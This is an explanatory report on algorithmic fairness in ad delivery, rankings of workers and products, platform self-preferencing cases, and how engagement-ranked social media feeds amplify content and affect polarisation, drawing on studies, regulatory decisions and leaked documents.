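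There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said in 2023 that the system would operate on all housing ads. But the published percentages wouldn't reveal it if Meta had. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would close this loophole. Guidehouse could also have checked for it by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and those that failed.

### A cheaper alternative

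Lambrecht and Tucker found that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so showing an ad to more women could use up its budget faster. To test whether the loss of reach was necessary, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

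Splitting the budget reached more people in every group in the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, and each person cost less to reach. So at least part of the lost reach seems to have come from Meta's design rather than from the goal of a balanced audience. Splitting the budget is also much easier to explain to an advertiser than a model that adjusts bids in ways the advertiser can't see.

The researchers acknowledge that splitting the budget this way isn't a finished replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of showings, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers also knew everyone's race and sex from voter records, while Meta would have to estimate race and would sometimes be wrong. Meta would also have to split the budgets itself, as it already does automatically for other purposes, because it bars advertisers from targeting housing ads by sex or race.

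Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) adapted the study for lawyers and enforcement agencies, to help them challenge this kind of discrimination.

### After June 2026

The settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026. The court's order to run the system and its power to enforce that order ended with it, so the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the system. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government permanently gave up its claims over Meta's pre-settlement conduct, but it could presumably sue over a skew that appeared later.

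Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still running. The Justice Department lists only five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, with a revision that December. The settlement required a report every four months, so about five more were due by the June 2026 deadline. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was last updated on January 24, 2025.

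The older limits on targeting have lasted longer. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers updated in May 2026, still says that advertisers running housing, job and financial ads can't choose the audience's sex or target a US area with a radius of less than 15 miles. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, found Meta's help page on these ad categories still online in late August, two months after the term ended. Neither page mentions the VRS.

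Researchers could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test. The 72 ads in the original test had a combined budget of $1,440.

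## Rankings of workers, dating profiles and goods

A recruiter looking for an engineer and a shopper looking for batteries both tend to choose from the first few results. A place near the top can mean a job or a sale for the people and companies being ranked, and one can move up only if another moves down. Much of the research covered in *Fair ranking* (2022) therefore treats exposure as a limited resource that the platform has to divide among them.

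### How attention falls with rank

Researchers often estimate the exposure of each position with a formula borrowed from tests of search quality:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first position gets 1, the second 0.631, the third 0.5, and the next three 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant. If the site sorts by score, the men take the top three places and get 2.131 units of exposure between them, while the women get 1.174. The women's average score is 4% lower than the men's, but their exposure is 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, but the formula gives 45%.)

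One remedy is to give each group exposure in proportion to its relevance, a form of "fairness of exposure". No single order of these six people would do this exactly, but the site can change the order from one search to the next. If it put the men first in 53% of searches and the women first in the other 47%, the women would get about 4% less exposure than the men, in line with their scores. If each applicant's relevance counts in proportion to their exposure, the results would be only about 0.5% less useful to employers on average. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a similar rule for individuals, called equity of attention, under which the total attention each person receives over many rankings should match their total relevance.

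Both rules take the relevance scores as given. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small advantage might come from 3% of employers being biased against women. In that case, giving exposure in proportion to relevance would still pass on some of the bias.

### Freelancers and job candidates

Customers' prejudices can also enter a ranking through reviews. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected about 13,500 profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for odd jobs, and Fiverr, where they buy services such as design. The researchers had people judge each worker's gender and race from the profile picture, then compared workers with otherwise similar profiles. On TaskRabbit, women had about 10% fewer reviews than men with the same experience, and Black workers had lower ratings than comparable workers. Gender and race also correlated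 with search rank on TaskRabbit, though the disadvantaged group varied by city.

A system that ranks workers by their reviews will reproduce whatever bias the reviewers have, so the gap doesn't show that TaskRabbit's software used anyone's race or gender. Some of the gap might also reflect differences in the quality of the work, which the researchers couldn't see.

For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. Women ranked slightly lower than men with the same visible qualifications. In about a third of the job titles, women as a group also ranked significantly lower than men as a group. Controlled experiments indicated that none of the sites used a candidate's inferred gender directly. The gap probably came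 from other differences between men's and women's CVs, so deleting gender from the data wouldn't have fixed it.

LinkedIn tried to fix the problem by re-ranking its results for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports that the company's baseline was the gender mix of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those candidates are women, about 40% of the results should be women, however far down the list the recruiter reads.

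The software keeps the original scores and fills the list one place at a time. At each place, it calculates the minimum number of candidates of each gender the list should have by that point, which is the gender's share of the pool multiplied by the place number and rounded down. If a gender is below its minimum, the software adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender still below its maximum, which is the same product rounded up.

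Suppose 40% of the pool are women and every man scores higher than every woman. Men take the first two places. At the third place, the minimum for women is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to 1, so the software adds a woman. A man takes the fourth place and a woman the fifth. Women hold the intended 40% of the top five places, but by the exposure formula they get only 30% of the attention, because they are third and fifth. LinkedIn's method balances the number of men and women better than it balances their exposure.

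In the randomised test mentioned earlier, which ran for three weeks in 2018 and covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. (Bandy's review gives the first figure as 50%, but LinkedIn's own paper gives 33%.) The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted didn't change significantly.

This is good evidence that a company can change who appears in its results without much harm to its business. But Geyik and colleagues report only the total number of messages, so we can't tell whether women received more of them. Like any baseline drawn from a qualified pool, LinkedIn's also can't correct for recruiters' criteria that exclude capable women.

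Newer audits have tested language models as CV rankers. The paired test by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), described earlier, covered nine occupations and used three models that turn text into lists of numbers. White-associated names did significantly better than Black-associated names in 85% of comparisons, while women's names did better than men's in 11%. Each comparison covered one model and one occupation, so the 85% measures how often the bias appeared, not its size.

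In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 language models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time. Rozado swapped the names between the CVs, so differences in the CVs can't explain this bias. The models also showed a position bias, as they tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

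The results differ partly because Wilson and Caliskan used models to measure the similarity of two texts, while Rozado used them to make a decision. Neither study tested a hiring product in use, and an employer can't safely assume that its own system has the bias researchers found in another.

### The Breeze dating app

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly active users, shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. Someone who ranks just below the cut-off therefore gets no exposure that day, whereas most dating apps let users keep scrolling if they dislike the first suggestions.

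de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, describe how the company came to suspect its own algorithm. Some users complained in a survey that their suggestions weren't ethnically diverse enough. Breeze then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned users.

Breeze's algorithm learned from profile texts and likes, without access to photos or ethnicity data, and it favoured people with a high chance of a match. Breeze believed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and most of its users were light-skinned. Dark-skinned users would therefore get fewer likes, and the algorithm would then show them to fewer people.

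Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to intervene. In September 2023, the Institute replied that it had to. App users are free to choose whom they date, but a company may not provide a worse service to one ethnic group, even if other users' preferences are unequal. The Institute held that the algorithm discriminated indirectly, and Breeze had offered no justification. The Institute added that correcting the problem wouldn't count as positive discrimination, because it would only put dark-skinned users in a more equal position.

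The decision is advisory and is based on fairly little evidence. The Institute accepted Breeze's account of what the algorithm did, and neither cited research on dating preferences. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the account is probably right, since American and European studies have found such preferences. Breeze would also have trouble checking whether a correction had worked, because it doesn't ask users about their ethnicity.

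### Google Shopping

LinkedIn and Breeze had no obvious reason to prefer one candidate or dater to another, but a platform that sells its own products has a financial reason to rank them first. *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) defines self-preferencing as a platform treating its own products or services better than the competing ones it carries.

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its price comparison service, Google Shopping. Google displayed its own service in a box with pictures, at or near the top of the results. Rival comparison sites appeared among the ordinary links, where they could be demoted by algorithms that didn't apply to Google's own service. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four. The Commission applied a standard of equal treatment, which required Google to position and display rivals using the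 same methods it used for itself.

The Commission also had evidence that the ten results on the first page got about 95% of all clicks, with about 35% going to the top result, while the first result on page two got about 1%. To show that this was not simply because top results are more relevant, the Commission cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The exposure formula predicts the same drop, but it also predicts that the eleventh result will get 28% as much exposure as the first, while the Commission's click figures suggest about 3%. If the formula is wrong, it probably understates how much a low rank reduces exposure.

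After the demotions, traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. Google argued that it was giving shoppers and advertisers what they wanted, and that the Commission had underestimated competition from Amazon. Google's service may well have been useful, but that doesn't explain why only its rivals could be demoted.

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. It said that a dominant company doesn't necessarily break competition law by favouring its own products, but found that Google had done so because it dominated search and discriminated against rivals that depended on its traffic and couldn't easily replace it.

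After the 2017 decision, Google let other comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. Whether this ended the abuse is still disputed. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal it had acted to end the practices. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* mentions a Stockholm judgment that awarded Klarna damages and found that the abuse had never stopped.

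### Google under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied to Google since March 2024, bans the largest platforms from favoring their own products and services in rankings. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking that ban, according to its announcement *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for a separate breach involving Google's app store. The Commission's search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

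PPC Land describes a three-part test in which the Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from search, whether others offered similar services, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. Google's solitaire game, for example, counts as a distinct service because playing a game is not searching the web. Prominence includes how often a service appears, how much information it shows and whether it has pictures or buttons.

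Google replied that the law lets a search engine show results in any format, including direct answers, and that users don't necessarily see these boxes as separate services. It also said the Commission had no evidence of harm to users or competitors. The Commission answered that it didn't need any. Under the DMA, it only has to show that Google ranked its own service more favourably than similar ones. This makes cases much easier to prove than under competition law, but it also means the decision is not evidence of how much anyone lost.

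The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, compared with a legal maximum of 10%. The order to change the results is probably more important. Google had 60 days to either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the extra prominence from its own. The Commission said Google had made substantial progress by starting to test changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results. The Commission was still discussing how the same principles would apply to AI Overviews.

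### Amazon's own brands

Studies of Amazon have reached different conclusions about whether it favours its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. They were also cheaper and had more reviews, which could justify a better position. After accounting for price, ratings, delivery and the other features they could see, the researchers still found an advantage of nearly four places. Sponsored listings had an advantage of about six and a half places. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no significant advantage.

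Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no self-preferencing in over a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. They measured how visible each product was in unpaid results across the whole site, not its position in particular searches. When a product's main seller changed between Amazon and another company, visibility changed significantly in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, which were 4.9% more visible when Amazon was the seller. Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close competitors.

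Both studies used roughly the same baseline, the position a product's price, quality and delivery would earn if someone else owned it, but they disagreed about which factors to include. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for sales when they compared sellers. If Amazon had boosted its sales by ranking itself highly, this adjustment could hide some of the favouritism. Farronato and colleagues had no data on clicks or purchases, so they might have mistaken real popularity for favouritism. The results could also both be right, because a product can rank well in the searches where it appears but appear in relatively few.

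Paid results may matter too, and a study of only unpaid results would miss them. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined recommendations on the pages of 5,352 battery products, only 17 of which were Amazon's own. Amazon's products received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots, compared with 46 in ordinary ones.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites. Until the end of October 2023, Amazon's own products ranked about 30 places higher than their price, ratings and other basic features would predict. The advantage then fell abruptly to about 20 places, roughly two months after the EU named Amazon as a company the Act would cover. Other major brands' positions didn't change.

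The sudden drop is better evidence than the 30-place advantage, because unmeasured qualities that make Amazon's products appealing are unlikely to change within weeks. It's less clear that the DMA caused the drop. The advantage also shrank outside the EU, and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon that September, partly over biased search results. Most of the drop came from a change in which Amazon products appeared in the results, and Amazon was discontinuing many of its own brands around that time. Amazon said in its compliance report that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and those of other sellers.

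Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) propose using results for buyers and sellers as the baseline. They call a ranking biased if a different order would produce a larger combined benefit for the two groups, with a chosen weight on each. This baseline is closer to what people care about than a list of product features, but it requires sales data that platforms rarely share.

EU regulators have acted on Amazon's rankings without settling that debate. The European Commission's *Case AT.40462* (2022) ended with binding commitments from Amazon and no finding that it had broken the law. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing which offer goes in the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button. In March 2024 the Commission began looking into Amazon's rankings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into Amazon's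 alleged self-preferencing under the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

On February 5, 2026, Germany's competition authority prohibited Amazon from influencing other sellers' prices and ordered it to pay €59 million, according to Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026). When Amazon's systems flagged a price as too high, the company would remove the offer from the site or exclude it from the Buy Box, according to Mondaq. The authority objected because Amazon was judging the prices of sellers it competes with. Rewarding low prices in a ranking otherwise seems reasonable, since hiding an expensive offer can help shoppers.

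## What engagement-ranked feeds amplify

Amazon can rank products by sales, but posts aren't sold, so most social media companies rank them by predicted engagement, using a weighted sum like X's. The choice of weights affects which posts rank highest because people like, share and argue with different things.

### A reply worth 27 likes

When Twitter released its weights in 2023, it was the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. With the figures listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the main part of it was:

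score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author engages with) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like the post, and the other terms are the same kind of prediction for other actions. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had 150 times.

The ranking formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, whether the reply is friendly or hostile. A photo of a new baby with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. A political insult with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415, so it would rank higher even though the user is ten times as likely to like the baby photo. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the user will reply and the poster will join the argument, which has a weight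 of 75, the insult gains another 0.375.

Twitter did penalize unpopular posts by giving a weight of −74 to negative feedback, such as muting the author or asking to see fewer similar posts. A 0.3% chance of negative feedback would lower the insult's original score by 0.222, to 0.193, below the baby photo's score. The ranking of an annoying post therefore depends heavily on whether users hide it or argue with it.

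The high weight for replies doesn't prove that Twitter wanted arguments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's 2026 code, points out that rare actions need larger weights to have any effect on the score. Under the 2023 weights, likes and replies would contribute equally on average if users liked 27 posts for every one they replied to. But replies seem to be more common than that. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that replies made up 6.8% of engagement in a sample of American users. Even if all the rest were likes, replies would contribute about twice as much as likes under those weights.

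### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over posts from businesses and publishers. He cited research suggesting that interacting with people online was better for well-being than passively reading or watching videos. The company was also worried, for commercial reasons, that users had been commenting and posting less.

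Under the new formula, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how closely the people involved were connected. It had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017.

The public learned these details from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US securities regulator. The newspaper began publishing stories about them that September. Haugen revealed her identity on television in early October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

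According to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other staff had found misinformation and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which the formula also rewarded.

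Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half, and finally to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were just as active as before. The drop in misinformation suggests that the ranking had been helping to spread it, though the press reports don't make clear how large the drop was. The 2019 finding is weaker evidence of this, because false stories might make people angry under any ranking.

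Staff also proposed ending a boost for posts likely to set off long chains of comments and reshares. Facebook ended the boost for civic and health topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure the staff were criticising.

Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that it had teams working to reduce the spread of harmful posts. Zuckerberg called the claim that the company pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. The documents show that Facebook kept rewarding angry reactions for a year or so after its own staff had linked them to misinformation, but they don't support the stronger accusation Zuckerberg was answering, that Facebook set out to make people angry.

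### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which had nearly 2 million daily users, as a baseline. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter. They counted who saw tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated

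amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

The ranked feed amplified every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one, while Germany showed no significant difference. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

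However, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because the party figure counts each user once, however many of the party's politicians that user sees. For example, two politicians from the same party might have separate audiences of 100 people each on the chronological feed and reach 150 people each on the ranked feed. If their ranked-feed audiences don't overlap, the party's reach grows from 200 people to 300. If 100 people see both politicians on the ranked feed, the party still reaches only 200, although each politician has gained 50%. The ranked feed may therefore have spread right-wing parties' tweets across a wider range of users without favouring the typical right-wing politician.

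The feed generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which counts against the common belief that engagement ranking favours political extremes. Among American news outlets, it amplified partisan ones somewhat more than neutral ones, but the size of the gap between left- and right-leaning outlets depended on whose ratings the researchers used.

Users were randomly assigned to feeds, so the study is strong evidence about exposure. It probably understates the feed's effect, because users with different feeds still shared tweets with each other. The study doesn't explain why the right gained more, though right-wing parties may have used Twitter differently. Party membership is also a poor measure of tone, since a politician from a moderate party can write a furious tweet.

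### Anger and what users say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten latest from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each one, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

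The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied), and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The study measured reactions to single tweets and didn't test whether those reactions lasted.

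Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18.

The researchers then re-sorted each reader's roughly 20 tweets by whether the reader had wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks. This made the attacks much less common and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side.

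The pool of 20 tweets limits these findings because Twitter chose half of them for their predicted engagement. People might welcome polite posts from opponents if the pool included more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they had to read every tweet, whereas people normally skip most of a feed.

### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with what users said they valued in life. In September and October 2024, 715 Americans ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts by accounts they followed. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

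They compared each person's ranking of the values with several others, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The averages were:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
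| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the feed tended to select the posts that least fit those values. The mismatch was much greater for Democrats than for Republicans. In a second study it appeared only for Democrats, while the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

The researchers think replies are the likely cause, though they acknowledge that they haven't tested this. They suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and X's software treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. The engagement data covered only 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 actions. X's actual weights at the time are also unknown. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the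 2025 code were set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere.

Another explanation is that the feed favored the same values for everyone, perhaps because posts expressing them were popular across X. It promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, it would suit Republicans better than Democrats without learning anything from users' own arguments in replies. The study found some support for this too, since the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

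The results also conflict somewhat with an earlier audit. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi studied 51 far-left volunteers and found that the ranked feed gave about 22% amplification to the far-left accounts they followed. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 43%. The algorithm may have changed between the two studies, and people who share the same politics don't necessarily share the same values.

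404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X didn't respond to a request for comment. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the finding was "no longer true". Bier said X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger), so in July 2026 it gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". According to Bier, this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

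Bier's account is good evidence that replies contributed to the problem, since X had strong reason to deny it. The improvement is harder to judge because Bier gave no data. The change in the code also seems smaller than a fifteenfold boost. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5, and X adds 15 for original posts by people who follow each other, which quadruples the weight. For everyone else's posts, a reply still has ten times the weight of a like.

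### Does engagement show what people want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that behaviour is better evidence than surveys. People may say they want serious news but spend their time reading gossip. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, and that in Twitter's own experiments people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

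The studies support part of this argument. Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Epstein's participants liked and reposted content that matched their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table shows this isn't true of likes or reposts.

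The argument is much weaker for replies and for politics. Someone who replies to a false claim about vaccines to correct it hasn't asked to see more of them. A wish to look respectable isn't enough to explain the survey answers, either. Milli's participants rated both sets of political tweets in the same survey without being told which was which, so that wish would explain their preference only if the set they preferred contained less of what they were embarrassed to enjoy. That is possible, since the ranked tweets were angrier. But people used Facebook just as much after it stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking, which suggests otherwise.

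Ranking by what users say they want would change feeds a great deal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people choose which values to promote and re-ranked their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order had an average correlation of only 0.06 with X's order, so about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This result doesn't show that people would be happier with the new feed after a month. Co-author Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to users' values could become echo chambers.

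Companies can rank posts using both engagement and users' survey answers about individual posts, and many already do. Milli and colleagues report that these surveys can help keep users, but that the answers are scarce and harder to predict than clicks, so engagement still dominates ranking.

### What people learn to post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking affects what people write as well as which existing posts a feed promotes, because people see which posts spread and write more like them. If so, an experiment could find that a ranked feed has little effect on its readers' beliefs even though the ranking is making everyone's feed worse.

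Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Facebook leak. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had complained about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, also complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive articles. Parties and publishers have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the 80% is an estimate, but strikingly, they complained about a system that was rewarding them.

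*Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. That alone doesn't show that politicians responded by attacking more.

William Brady and colleagues followed more than 7,000 Twitter users across 12.7 million tweets for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They found that people who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Those likes and shares came from other people, so the same thing could happen on a chronological feed. A ranked feed can strengthen this effect by showing outraged posts to more people, but the study didn't measure how much.

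If engagement ranking has led people to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so the gap Milli and colleagues measured would understate how much anger ranking has added.

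## Whether ranked feeds change political views

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit to test whether seeing angrier or more partisan posts changes their political views. The results seem to conflict.

Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. People usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the average gap among Americans has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

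### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment run around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics and Meta staff moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one.

Users who switched from the ranked feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content there. On Facebook they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil language. But their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

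Some of these changes could have cancelled each other out. If untrustworthy posts make people more hostile and civil ones make them less so, a feed with more of both might have no overall effect. Other experiments in the same project changed one thing at a time. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts didn't detectably change opinions either.

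Nick Clegg of Meta wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reported that Meta and the academics privately disagreed about whether the results supported that claim. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* objected that the experiments didn't address the main criticism of engagement ranking, which is that it encourages people to write divisive posts. That objection is sound, because posts written for a ranked feed also appear in chronological feeds.

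The experiments were also too short to test whether social media has contributed much to America's divisions, according to an analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham (Cunningham, 2023). Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, which summarises the analysis, puts the effect of about six weeks of changed ranking at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or about 0.003 every six weeks. Even if Facebook's ranking had caused all of that growth, six weeks without it might have made a difference far too small to detect. Cunningham gives other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

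### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, even though the changes altered the experiment's baseline feed.

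Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed's share would have been 78% of the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76), a gap of 22% rather than 41%. The measures applied for only part of the experiment, so the usual gap was probably between the two.

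This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation might have exaggerated the drop they measured. Still, the estimate suggests that Facebook's usual ranking also showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the original study reported.

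It's harder to say how the emergency measures affected the results on attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* says the measures were also meant to slow viral posts and increase moderation of inflammatory ones. The ranked feed may therefore have been calmer than usual, which could have hidden a polarising effect. The exact timing and effects of most of the changes are not public.

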